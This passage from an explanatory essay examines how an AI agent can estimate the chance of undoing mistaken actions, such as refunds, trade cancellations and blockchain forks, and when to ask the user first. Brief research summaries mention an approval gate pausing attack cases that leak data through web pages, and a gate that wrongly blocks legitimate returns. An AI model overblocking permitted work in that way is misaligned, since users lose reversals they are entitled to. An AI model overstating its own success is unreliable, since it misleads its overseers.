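When people are mostly willing, allowing a single refusal doubles the chance of success, and majority rule makes success almost certain. But majority rule also overrides the people who refuse, much as a liability rule overrides an owner. Those people have consented only if they accepted majority rule earlier.

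People rarely decide independently. The ten guests may all read the same storm warning, or wait to see what the most respected member of the group does. If they always decide alike, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9, compared with 0.35 if they decide independently. Their interests can also conflict. If every way of sharing the cancellation cost gives exactly one guest a bad deal, and that guest refuses, the chance that all ten agree is zero, even though each guest still agrees nine times in ten when all are equally likely to get the bad deal. So if we know only how often each guest agrees, the chance that they all agree could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

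Money can create the same conflict. If cancelling is worth 1,000 euros to the user and costs each of ten guests 20, the user can compensate them all and still gain. But once nine guests have accepted 50 euros each, the tenth can demand up to 550, so everyone who foresees this would like to be last. The user can remove the advantage of waiting by offering everyone the same amount, valid only if all ten accept, though any guest can still refuse.

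Heller (1998) studied this problem in property in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*. In an anticommons, several owners can each exclude others from a resource, and none of them can effectively use it, so people use it too little. Heller's main example was Moscow in the 1990s, where shops stood empty while kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods. *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons* later re-examined that example, but the difficulty with many vetoes doesn't depend on why Moscow's shops were empty.

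Buchanan and Yoon modeled the anticommons mathematically in *Symmetric Tragedies*. A simple case of this kind shows that many vetoes can make a deal unlikely even when nobody loses anything by consenting. Suppose the reversal is worth between 0 and 1 to the agent, with every value equally likely, and each of n counterparts sets a separate price for consent without knowing that value. A single counterpart earns the most on average by charging 1/2, and the agent pays half the time. Two counterparts each charge 1/3, for a total of 2/3, and the agent pays one time in three. With n counterparts, the total price is n/(n + 1) and the chance of a deal is 1/(n + 1), so ten counterparts reach a deal with the agent only 1 time in 11.

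The ten together also earn only about a third of what a single counterpart would. If someone can negotiate for the whole group, such as a residents' association or a lawyer for all the owners, both the agent and the group are likely to do better.

### Knight Capital's trades

When an error affects thousands of strangers, an agent can't realistically ask each of them. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, began sending unintended orders because a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, 212 customer orders set off an old program that kept trading after it had filled them. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas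 LLC*, 2013).

Knight had little to bargain with because its losses were largely other traders' gains, and undoing the trades would have cost those traders about as much as it saved Knight. Its main hope was that an exchange would cancel the trades without the other traders' agreement.

The New York Stock Exchange had a rule for cancelling trades. Two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, share prices had crashed and recovered within minutes, and the exchanges had decided only afterwards which trades to cancel. They chose trades in stocks that had fallen by more than 60 per cent, Spicer and Kerber reported at the time. The SEC noted reports that the lack of clear guidelines had added to the confusion, and cited a statement about that day by Knight's general counsel. In September 2010 the SEC approved new rules to "set forth clearer standards and curtail discretion", as it later described them (SEC,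 2012).

The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change Amending Rule 128* (2010) describes the exchange's version. If an error affected at least 20 stocks within five minutes, the exchange would cancel every trade priced at least 30 per cent away from a reference price, and nobody could appeal. The exchange could use a lower limit if its own systems had failed, but not if a trader's had.

The exchange examined trades in about 140 stocks and cancelled some trades in only six of them, according to MPR News' *Firm says it has fixed cause of trading glitch* (2012). One of the six was Wizzard Software, which rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the night before. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at or above $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange*, which lists the limit for each stock. Most prices moved much less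 than Wizzard's. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of the trades and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, but a move of that size could still fall far short of the limit for cancellation.

Over the following weekend, Knight asked the SEC for an exemption, and the SEC refused (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said "we would have liked to see more flexibility". Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, later said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes (Financial Planning, *Schapiro*). A group of financial firms rescued Knight, whose shareholders lost about 70 per cent of their stake.

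Anyone who knew the 30 per cent limit could have predicted within the hour that most of the trades would stand. The rule also made a later appeal very unlikely to succeed, because an exemption would have brought back the discretion that the SEC had just removed. In January 2023, the exchange itself skipped the opening auction for some stocks. It identified more than 250 affected stock symbols and declared some of the trades void, The Edge Singapore reported. Before relying on such a rule, an agent should check whose errors it covers.

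### The Ethereum fork

The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the program to take a large part of the fund's money. Friendly hackers tried to take the money back in much the same way but only partly succeeded, according to Fortune (2016). A waiting period in the fund's code kept the attacker from spending the stolen money for several weeks.

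Ethereum had no rule for reversing a theft. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the software that all the network's computers run, which would move the stolen ether without the attacker's signature. In *To fork or not to fork*, written for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, Wilcke (2016) wrote that this decision could not be made by the foundation "or any other single entity".

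The community improvised a vote on a website called Carbonvote, where each ether counted as one vote. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported that about 87 per cent supported the fork. According to OpenSea, 3.96 million ether voted for it and 0.57 million against. OpenSea also says that about 15 per cent of all ether was at stake in the fund, which implies that only about 6 per cent of the total supply took part in the vote.

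The fork went ahead on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which the fund's investors could withdraw it. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85 per cent of miners, who run the computers that add transactions to the record, had joined the fork. The investors had already received about 4.5 million ether. Six days later, Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, announced that the foundation would concentrate on the new version, citing the vote and the number of applications that had adopted it.

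Opponents objected that Ethereum was supposed to keep a record nobody could alter. They couldn't stop the fork, but the majority couldn't force them to join it, so some kept running the old software. People who had held ether before the fork now had coins on both networks. The theft was never reversed on the old network, now called Ethereum Classic. The investors recovered their ether on the network most people used, but the fork split Ethereum permanently.

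Before the theft, an agent would have had no good way to estimate the chance of such a rescue. In the weeks after it, the agent could have followed the vote and the miners' choices, which were better evidence than the network's reputation for irreversibility.

### The vote on the Cetus theft

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui cryptocurrency network. The attacker moved about $61 million to Ethereum before anyone could stop it, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. Sui's validators, the operators who confirm its transactions, froze the other $162 million by setting their computers to ignore the attacker's accounts.

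Freezing the money took less agreement than returning it. Each validator's influence depends on its stake, the coins that it and its supporters have committed to the network. Validators with more than a third of all stake can block an account, and 19 of them held that much, according to Chainflow (2025), a company that runs a validator. The validators froze the money without a vote. A first proposal to move it without the attacker's signature was withdrawn within hours because of the backlash, Blockworks reported.

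Cetus then asked for a vote. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) sets out the rules. The proposal would pass if validators with more than half of the stake voted yes or no, and the yes votes represented more stake than the no votes. Slightly more than a quarter of the stake could therefore have been enough to pass it. The foundation excluded its own stake from the count. Voting was to last up to seven days but could end after two if the remaining votes couldn't stop the proposal from passing.

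Validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended after two days. The money went to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec each held two keys. Cetus planned to cover the missing $61 million from its reserves and a loan from the foundation.

Chainflow voted yes because it considered the repayment plan sound and expected the foundation to develop clear guidelines for later cases. But it said the community should have built a process before needing one, and that two days was too little time for validators to consult the people whose stake they represented. It also pointed out that many validators held a lot of stake from the foundation. Excluding the foundation's own votes did not remove that possible conflict of interest.

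The Sui Foundation set out the voting rules only after the theft, when the victim was known and the money was already frozen, which probably made agreement easier. The next victim can cite the vote as a precedent but might not get the same result. The size of the loss also matters. The DAO and Cetus thefts threatened whole networks, so thousands of people had a reason to act. Someone who sends 400 euros in tokens to the wrong address suffers a similar kind of loss, but nobody will organise a vote to recover it.

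## Combining chance, cost and delay into an estimate

Returning a wrongly ordered desk takes several steps, and any of them can fail. An agent can estimate the chance that each step succeeds and combine these into a chance that the whole return succeeds.

### The steps of a reversal

A reversal that depends on other people succeeds only if:

1. someone notices the error in time (N);
2. a route exists, such as a right of withdrawal or a recall procedure (R);
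3. the counterpart agrees, or somebody compels it (A);
4. the counterpart carries out the undo (C);
5. nothing has overtaken the undo, such as a colleague's later work (U).

The chance that all five happen is

P = P(N) × P(R | N) × P(A | N, R) × P(C | N, R, A) × P(U | N, R, A, C)

The bar means "given that", so each chance applies only if the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a shop accepts 80 per cent of all return requests but only 50 per cent of those it receives in the second week. If the user tends to notice mistakes in the second week, the agent should use 50 per cent.

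Somebody has to notice an error before it can be undone. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the bureau notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78 per cent of them did not know they were being defrauded. A desk in the wrong colour is easier to spot than fraud, but a subscription that renews at a higher price may not be.

Later events can make an undo harder or more harmful. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner, who had fallen for a different scam, had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong, so the FBI had to start a second, international freeze. Undoing a change to a shared file can destroy newer work, so Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking separately that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate changes have survived.

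### The 400-euro desk

Suppose an assistant orders the wrong desk online in the EU and pays by card. The user can't use the desk or resell it, but can withdraw from the contract within 14 days. The chances below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Step | Assumed chance |
|---|---|
| The user notices the error in time | 0.9 |
| A route exists | 1 |
| The seller agrees to the refund | 0.8 |
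| If the seller refuses, the user wins a card dispute | 0.4 |
| The refund arrives | 0.95 |
| Nothing has overtaken the return | 1 |

The card dispute is a fallback, so it counts only in the cases where the seller refuses:

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88

The chance of reversal is then

0.9 × 0.88 × 0.95 ≈ 0.75

The 0.4 has to be the success rate of disputes with sellers who have already refused. Those sellers are more likely than others to have evidence or be willing to fight. If cardholders win 70 per cent of all disputes and the agent uses that figure, its estimate is 0.94 instead of 0.88. The rate for each further fallback likewise has to come from cases where everything before it has failed.

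Returning the desk costs 30 euros. If the return succeeds, the user loses those 30 euros, and otherwise the user loses the full 400. The expected loss from a wrong order is therefore

0.25 × 400 + 0.75 × 30 ≈ 122 euros

(using the unrounded chance of 0.7524). An agent that assumes returns always work would put the loss at 30 euros, a quarter of that.

Suppose each week without the money costs the user 2 euros, the seller takes four weeks to pay, and a bank dispute takes 14. The delay then costs 8 euros if the refund comes from the seller and 28 if it comes through the bank. Weighting these amounts by how often each route succeeds adds about 7 euros to the user's expected loss, bringing it to 129.

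The shop also loses 100 euros on each returned desk, as in the earlier bargaining example. At a 75 per cent chance of return, its expected loss is 75 euros per wrong order. The agent should list this separately from the user's loss, because the law makes the shop bear it when a consumer withdraws. An agent that leaves it out will underestimate the cost of careless ordering whenever someone else pays.

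### When many copies make the same mistake

Suppose a thousand copies of the assistant misread the same product page and order the wrong desk from the same shop. The shop has nowhere to put a thousand returned desks and may suspect fraud. If the chance that it agrees falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the calculation becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

0.9 × 0.58 × 0.95 ≈ 0.50

The expected loss rises to about 217 euros per order, or 217,000 euros in total instead of 122,000. Copies of an agent that each estimate one order would miss this increase, because each copy has data on only one return request.

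A shared decision makes the number of reversals less predictable, even if the average chance stays the same. If a thousand shops each decide independently on one order, with a 0.8 chance of agreeing, about 752 orders will be reversed, and the number will almost always be between 710 and 795. If one shop makes a single decision for all thousand orders, the average is still 752, but there is an 80 per cent chance that about 855 are reversed and a 20 per cent chance that only about 342 are.

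Stolen bank accounts pose a similar problem. The FBI reports that one incident can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks, so the victim needs many freezes at once. But an earlier request can help a later one. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the account that had received the Missouri buyer's money. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it.

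An agent can't remove shared errors just by asking several models for an estimate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models of the time to predict whether coding agents would complete each of 100 software tasks. Before the work began, the three models agreed on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

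### Choosing a base rate

The natural starting point for each step is a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which it succeeded. This rate depends on which cases count as similar. The share of money that the FBI helped freeze in 2025 was 58 per cent overall but 50 per cent where the victim was 60 or older. Among businesses in critical sectors such as energy and health care, the share ranged from 31 to 100 per cent by sector. There were only 655 such cases across 14 sectors, so some of the extreme figures may be based on only a few transfers.

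A narrow class of past cases resembles the new case more closely, but its rate is less reliable. An agent can compromise by starting from the broader class's rate and moving towards the narrow one's as cases accumulate. Suppose a shop has accepted all three returns the agent has made there, and similar shops accept 70 per cent. If the agent gives the broader rate the weight of ten cases, its estimate is (3 + 7) / 13, or about 77 per cent, which is more sensible than the 100 per cent it would get from the three returns alone.

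Success rates also change over time. The FBI froze 71 per cent of the money in its domestic cases in 2023 and 61 per cent in 2025. In a different set of cases, Security Magazine reported that successful recoveries fell from 42 per cent in 2021 to 24 per cent in 2022. An agent that used the 2021 figure in 2022 would have been far too optimistic.

### Counting only those who asked

PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank* reports that 53 per cent of victims who told their bank recovered most or all of their money, compared with 12 per cent of those who did not. Telling the bank may explain only part of this 41-point difference, because people may be more likely to report a scam when they notice it early or have good evidence, and both would help them anyway.

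An agent learns whether a seller would agree only if it asks. Statisticians call this kind of difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem*, which named it, uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same gap in a set of small loans. Repayment records showed whether a model was right to refuse a loan that the loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have approved. One can still find upper and lower limits by assuming first that all the missing cases would have gone badly, and then that all would have gone well.

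For example, suppose an assistant had 200 unwanted orders, asked for a refund for the 120 that looked promising, and got 96. Its success rate on those requests is 80 per cent. The rate for all 200 orders is 48 per cent if the other 80 sellers would all have refused, and 88 per cent if they would all have agreed. The 40-point gap equals the share of orders for which the assistant never asked.

The assistant could narrow this gap by asking the sellers in a random sample of the doubtful cases. If it asks 20 of the 80 and four agree, the best estimate for all 200 orders is 56 per cent. Asking is reasonable if the user really wants those refunds, but the assistant should not waste shop employees' time just to collect data.

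Some kinds of request may never appear in the records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when people always decide a certain kind of case the same way, a model has to extrapolate to those cases and may be wrong. If nobody has ever asked a shop to take back a desk with a sawn-off leg, its record of ordinary returns is poor evidence of whether it would agree. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting recovery in neurological patients, uses ordinary measures where the outcome is known and experts' judgement where it is not. For returns, the expert could be someone who has worked at a returns desk. Their guess is weaker evidence than a shop's actual answer, so the agent should keep the two kinds of evidence separate.

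### How the chance falls with time

The chance of recovering a stolen bank transfer falls within days. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, is most likely to recover the money if law enforcement hears of the fraud within 72 hours (FinCEN, 2026). CertifID's *Wire transfer fraud recovery* quotes Matt O'Neill, a former US Secret Service official, as saying that success typically fell to the "low single digits" after 24 hours. The exact figure deserves some doubt because CertifID sells protection against this kind of fraud and O'Neill was describing his experience rather than a published count.

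An agent should weight the chance of undoing an action at each moment by how likely the user is to notice the mistake then. Suppose a recall succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the first day and 5 per cent afterwards, and the user notices half of all mistakes on the first day and the rest later. The 60 per cent applies only to mistakes noticed on the first day, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 33 per cent.

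Other chances drop suddenly at a deadline. The right to withdraw from the desk purchase is as strong on day 13 as on day 2, but it is gone on day 15. Trying one route can also use up the time for another. An assistant that negotiates with the seller for four months may miss the deadline for its fallback, a card dispute.

### Counterparts who change their rules

A forecast can also change what it predicts. If an assistant expects easy refunds, it orders less carefully, so the shop receives more returns and may tighten its policy.

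Suppose the shop's rate of agreement is 0.9 minus half of the assistant's estimate of that rate. An assistant that starts with an estimate of 0.8 finds that the shop agrees to only 50 per cent of its requests. It lowers its estimate to 0.5 and orders more carefully, and the shop then agrees to 65 per cent. If the assistant keeps updating its estimate, the next rates are 0.575 and about 0.61, and they settle at 0.6, where the estimate matches the rate it produces. If the shop reacted more than twice as strongly, the values would swing more widely each time instead of settling.

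Researchers call this performative prediction. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) combine it with the problem of missing answers. They build on an earlier result that repeated retraining settles at a stable model if people's reactions are mild enough, and show that this can fail when the model learns only from the cases it accepted.

Their proof uses a lender whose applicants would all repay. The lender accepts one group, a tenth of the total, and never learns whether the rest would repay. Its simple model has a single weight that raises one group's score by as much as it lowers the other's. The accepted borrowers all repay, which pushes the weight as high as it can go, and the model then predicts with near certainty that the other nine-tenths would default. An assistant that asks only large shops for refunds could be just as wrong about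 small ones.

Valdrighi and colleagues give each case with an unseen outcome a range for its probability and train the model against the less favourable end. They prove that each round of training then stays within a limited distance of the result with complete records, and that this distance shrinks as the ranges narrow. In lending simulations, the method performed nearly as well as a model with access to every outcome. But the ranges must contain the true probabilities. If a shop has just rewritten its returns policy, the true probability may fall outside a range based on last year's answers.

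### Scoring and correcting the forecasts

An agent can check its estimates by recording each one and comparing it with what happened. The standard measure is the Brier score, (c − y)², where c is the forecast and y is 1 if the reversal succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better. If the true chance is p, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and the second term is smallest when c equals p, so an honest forecast gets the lowest average score, which is the best. With a true chance of 0.75, a forecast of 0.75 scores 0.1875 on average and a forecast of 0.95 scores 0.2275. Using the absolute difference between c and y would reward exaggeration, because a forecast of 1 would score 0.25 on average, better than the 0.375 for an honest 0.75.

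In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used this kind of scoring to train a small, older language model on text-based household tasks. At every step, the model output a probability that it would finish the task, and its reward depended on whether it finished. The average gap between these probabilities and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

The model mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. An assistant might similarly learn that furniture is harder to return than books without learning which furniture returns will fail. Comparing its forecasts with actual outcomes within one kind of purchase would show whether this has happened.

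Untrained estimates can be far too high. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished work and predicted success 77 per cent of the time, when the true rate was 22 per cent. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73 per cent against a true rate of 35 per cent. Platt scaling, a standard correction, fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated chances into observed frequencies. It reduced the average gap between the two for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.01.

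This correction didn't make the model better at telling good work from bad. A forecaster that always gives the average success rate is also perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for choosing between two shops. Asking the models to look for faults before giving an estimate also reduced overconfidence. It may have helped two of the three models spot failures, though the samples were too small to be sure. An assistant could list the reasons a seller might refuse before it estimates the chance that the seller will agree.

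The agent should score the final result of a reversal as well as each step. It should score the final result on a fixed date, such as 60 days after the request, and count money that hasn't arrived by then as a missed deadline. If it leaves out unfinished cases, it will drop many of the slow and disputed ones, and its record will look better than it is.

### Counting only permissible requests

An agent should count only routes that it could use without deceit or pressure. Suppose the withdrawal period for the desk has passed and the seller has the same 0.8 chance of agreeing as a favour. Regret is not an honest ground for a card dispute, so that fallback is unavailable. The chance of reversal is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68, and the expected loss is 147 euros. Counting a false complaint to the bank that would succeed 40 per cent of the time would lower the expected loss to 122 euros,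 but the assistant must not tell that lie, as with the false damage report discussed earlier.

Leaving out reversals obtained by lying to the bank makes the forecast less accurate, because some users will lie whatever the assistant does, and more purchases will be reversed than the estimate implies. That matters to a bank predicting how many disputes it will receive. But the assistant needs to decide how much risk it can responsibly accept on the user's behalf, and a fraud that somebody else might commit shouldn't make a careless order acceptable.

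The rule is also hard to apply to published rates, which mix honest and dishonest requests. If 60 per cent of all requests succeed, a third of all requests are false, and the false ones succeed 90 per cent of the time, then honest requests succeed only 45 per cent of the time. Usually nobody knows how many requests are false, so the agent has to treat the published rate as probably too high and lower the bottom of its range.

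Pressure is harder to define than deceit. One reminder after a week is fine, but people will disagree about whether a fifth is. The agent can leave doubtful methods out of its main estimate and state how much they would add. If including them would change the answer, the agent should tell the user before acting.

### One number, a range and the weakest step

A single figure of 0.75 doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. Suppose the chance of noticing the error is between 0.8 and 0.95, the chance that the seller agrees is between 0.6 and 0.9, the chance of winning a dispute is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the chance that the refund arrives is between 0.9 and 0.98. The chance of reversal is then between 0.49 and 0.89, and the expected loss is between 69 and 219 euros.

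Critics of ranges are right that a forecaster who fears blame will make every range wide, and a range of 0 to 1 is useless even though it is never wrong. For a single small purchase, the user needs one number to decide, and the range may not change the decision. Combining the worst values of every input also exaggerates the uncertainty, unless one cause could make them all bad together, such as a shop being close to bankruptcy.

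Small errors add up. If the agent overestimates each of the three main factors (0.9, 0.88 and 0.95) by 0.1, the true chance is 0.53 instead of 0.75. The agent can give a range to warn the user of this, and it can test its ranges as well as its single numbers. If it gives 80 per cent ranges for the refund rates of 50 groups of purchases, about 40 of the observed rates should fall inside them, allowing for chance variation in small groups.

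The step most worth improving is the one that most affects the overall chance, which may not be the one with the lowest probability. In the desk example, the lowest probability is the 0.4 for a card dispute, but it matters only if the seller refuses. Raising it by 0.1 increases the chance that somebody agrees or is compelled from 0.88 to 0.90, while raising the seller's 0.8 by the same amount increases it to 0.94. The best way to improve the odds is therefore to make the seller more likely to agree. A useful report would be "about 75 per cent, plausibly 49 to 89, and most likely to fail because the seller refuses".

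### Expected value and the worst case

The calculations so far use expected values, which weight each outcome by its probability. The strong reversal budgets described earlier depend only on the worst outcome. Canonaco and colleagues note that adding probabilities to their models would produce a different kind of planning problem, where the goal is to minimise average cost.

In the worst case for the desk, the user pays 30 euros to send it back and never gets the refund, losing 430 euros in total. This worst-case loss is the same whether the shop agrees to 99 per cent of returns or 10 per cent, but with the other inputs unchanged, the expected loss is 86 euros at 99 per cent and 254 euros at 10 per cent.

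Expected value has the opposite weakness, because it can make a ruinous loss look moderate. If losing 400 euros would leave the user unable to pay the rent, the harm is much greater than 400 euros. The agent can add this harm to its estimate: if missing the rent is as bad as losing another 600 euros, the expected loss rises from 122 euros to about 270. But the agent has to know about the rent, and the result still depends on estimated chances that may be wrong.

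A compromise is to use the worst value within a plausible range, as Valdrighi and colleagues do for unseen cases. For the desk, this gives 219 euros, which is more cautious than 122, and the estimate is still lower for a good shop than for a bad one. In the worst case for the thousand orders, every return fails and the loss is 430,000 euros. This is very unlikely, but a provider that has promised to reimburse its users should know whether it could pay.

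## Deciding whether to act, and arranging the undo beforehand

An assistant that estimates the expected loss from a wrong desk order at 122 euros must then choose whether to place the order, check with the user first, or arrange better terms for undoing the purchase.

### When to ask first

An agent should ask the person it acts for before acting if

p × L × c > k

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the expected loss from a wrong action after any attempt to undo it, c is the chance that asking catches the error, and k is the loss from asking, including the user's time and any harm from the delay.

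Suppose one order in ten is wrong and the user catches 90 per cent of the errors the assistant asks about. Asking is then worth 0.1 × 122 × 0.9, or about 11 euros. If the question takes a minute of the user's attention, worth 1 euro, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of error is above about 0.9 per cent.

Reversibility affects the value of asking through L. If nobody would take the desk back, L would be 400 euros and asking would be worth 36 euros. For a 3-euro cable, asking is worth at most 27 cents, so the assistant should order it without asking.

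The 122 euros cover only the user's loss. The shop can also expect to lose 75 euros on a wrong order, which raises the value of asking to about 18 euros. Asking is worth much more when many copies of the assistant may make the same error. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a product page has misled a thousand copies, the expected loss from a wrong batch is 217,000 euros, and having one employee of the provider check the page is worth about 19,500 euros.

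The catch rate depends on how the agent words its question and how often it asks. "Shall I order the desk?" invites a quick yes, so the user is more likely to catch the error if the agent says "This desk is 140 centimetres wide and your wall is 130." Needless questions make later ones less useful, because the user may begin to approve requests without reading them. If the user then catches only 20 per cent of errors, asking about the desk is worth about 2.40 euros instead of 11.

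### Five classes of action

Some developers put a gate between an agent and its tools, a program that classifies each action before it runs and then lets it through, blocks it or asks the user. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes.

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent's side can restore the recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
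| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an accepted equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without explicit permission |

A purchase can't be R1 if the refund needs the seller's consent, because R1 requires that restoration not depend on another person. If the shop's terms promise a refund minus postage, the purchase is probably R3, because somebody at the shop has to inspect the desk. It also seems to fit R2, since the next step and its cost are known, but the scheme applies the highest class that fits. Once the return period has passed, the purchase is R3 or R4, depending on whether a possible favour counts as a way to recover. The classes don't distinguish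 a shop that grants nine in ten late returns from one that grants none.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools that agents can call, and rated 115 of them irreversible and 333 harmless. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels. This match rate shows that the definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved an AI system's suggestions. Sufi left two more tools unrated for lack of evidence about how they worked. Both handled money; one set up a payment recipient and the other converted currency.

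They also replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when the gate would have asked for approval. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple gate that distinguishes only reading from writing. The gate would have paused the relevant action in all 29 attack cases that the researchers could trace, compared with 18 for the simple gate. This advantage came entirely from treating web pages as a possible route for leaking data.

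The finer classes therefore did not reduce the number of requests. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally completed its task, only 119 would have gone through without a request. The gate's decision also does not depend on p or the size of the loss, so a 3-euro cable and a 400-euro desk get the same decision if both are R3. A gate could use the classes to select actions that need a closer look, then apply the ask-first rule to those.

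### Gates that search for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a gate that looks for a sequence of steps that would undo an action before allowing it. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tools can undo its effects and at what loss. An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry. A compensating step scores

w × (1 − loss)

and an action that uses something up or has effects outside the system scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. With w at 0.95, for example, a cancellation fee with a loss of 0.1 gives 0.855 and passes, while a loss of 0.2 gives 0.76 and fails.

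Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using six language models. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. For the shop, most models did worse, and one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

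In the shop, the gate most often blocked the calls the agent uses to accept returns and exchanges, which plausibly explains the results there. It scored these calls 0 because it counted them as having effects outside the system. Accepting a return is itself hard to undo, so the gate stopped the shop from granting the reversals customers had asked for. This matters for refunds because a gate that scores each action separately can't account for hard-to-undo actions that are repairs.

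Even the airline gains may have come mostly from refusing more often, with little contribution from the search. A version restricted to exact inverses, of which the airline had none, blocked nearly every change and still gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests.

For a buyer's agent, a refund would count as compensation if whoever wrote the entries listed it that way. The gate would then check that a return procedure exists, but not whether this seller is likely to agree. Using the probability of consent as each step's score would not fix this, because the gate takes the lowest score instead of multiplying the scores. Three steps that each succeed 85 per cent of the time would score 0.85 and pass, although all three succeed together only 61 per cent of the time.

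Zhai and colleagues' scheme doesn't account for a counterpart who refuses, but their work is more useful on timing. When a user changes their mind mid-task, their agent goes back only as far as the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and can't be exactly undone. On simulated tasks, this worked about as well as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. They also suggest leaving irreversible steps until late. An assistant buying a desk can measure the room, compare models and check the delivery date before it pays, so there is no purchase to reverse if the user changes their mind before then.

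### What developers tell their agents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out general rules for how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It treats mistakes in carrying out a task separately, and recommends measures such as controlling side effects to limit them. The distinction matters for the catch rate because a user can correct a wrong assumption about the colour they want, but confirming "the black desk" doesn't stop the assistant from then clicking on the white one.

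In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. To apply this ask-first rule to a purchase, an agent still needs to estimate L, which requires knowing how the seller treats returns.

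### Refundable terms

Asking the user reduces the chance of a wrong order. The agent can also reduce the loss from a wrong order by getting the shop to agree to an undo before the agent commits. Getting that agreement while other shops are still competing for the sale avoids hold-up, where the shop can charge more for the undo because the buyer is already committed.

The simplest method is to buy on refundable terms. Suppose the law gives the user no right to withdraw, and a shop sells the desk for 400 euros without returns, or for somewhat more with them. A wrong order without returns costs the user 400 euros. The right to return the desk reduces that expected loss to about 84 euros if the user notices 90 per cent of errors in time, the shop pays 95 per cent of the refunds it owes and postage costs 30 euros. If one order in ten is wrong, that right is worth 0.1 × (400 − 84), or about 32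 euros.

If asking the user has already removed nine errors in ten, the same right is worth only about 3 euros. Questions and refundable terms are partly substitutes, so an agent that has asked needs to recalculate what refundable terms are worth before paying for them, or it wastes its user's money. Refundable terms still cover some errors that questions miss, such as a desk that wobbles, which a user can't tell from a photograph but will notice once the desk is in the room.

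A shop will sometimes agree in advance, at no charge, to accept a return. Before ordering a desk, the assistant can write to the shop and ask whether it would take the desk back after three weeks if it doesn't suit the room. If the shop clearly says yes, it owes the user a return that it could otherwise have refused. The promise helps only if the person answering has authority to make it, the answer is in writing, and the user can meet its conditions. A promise to accept "unopened" desks is useless to someone who needs to see the desk assembled, and no terms fully protect a buyer if the shop goes bankrupt.

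### A delay before execution

An agent can also prepare an action, tell the user and wait before carrying it out. During the wait, the user can cancel without anyone else's consent.

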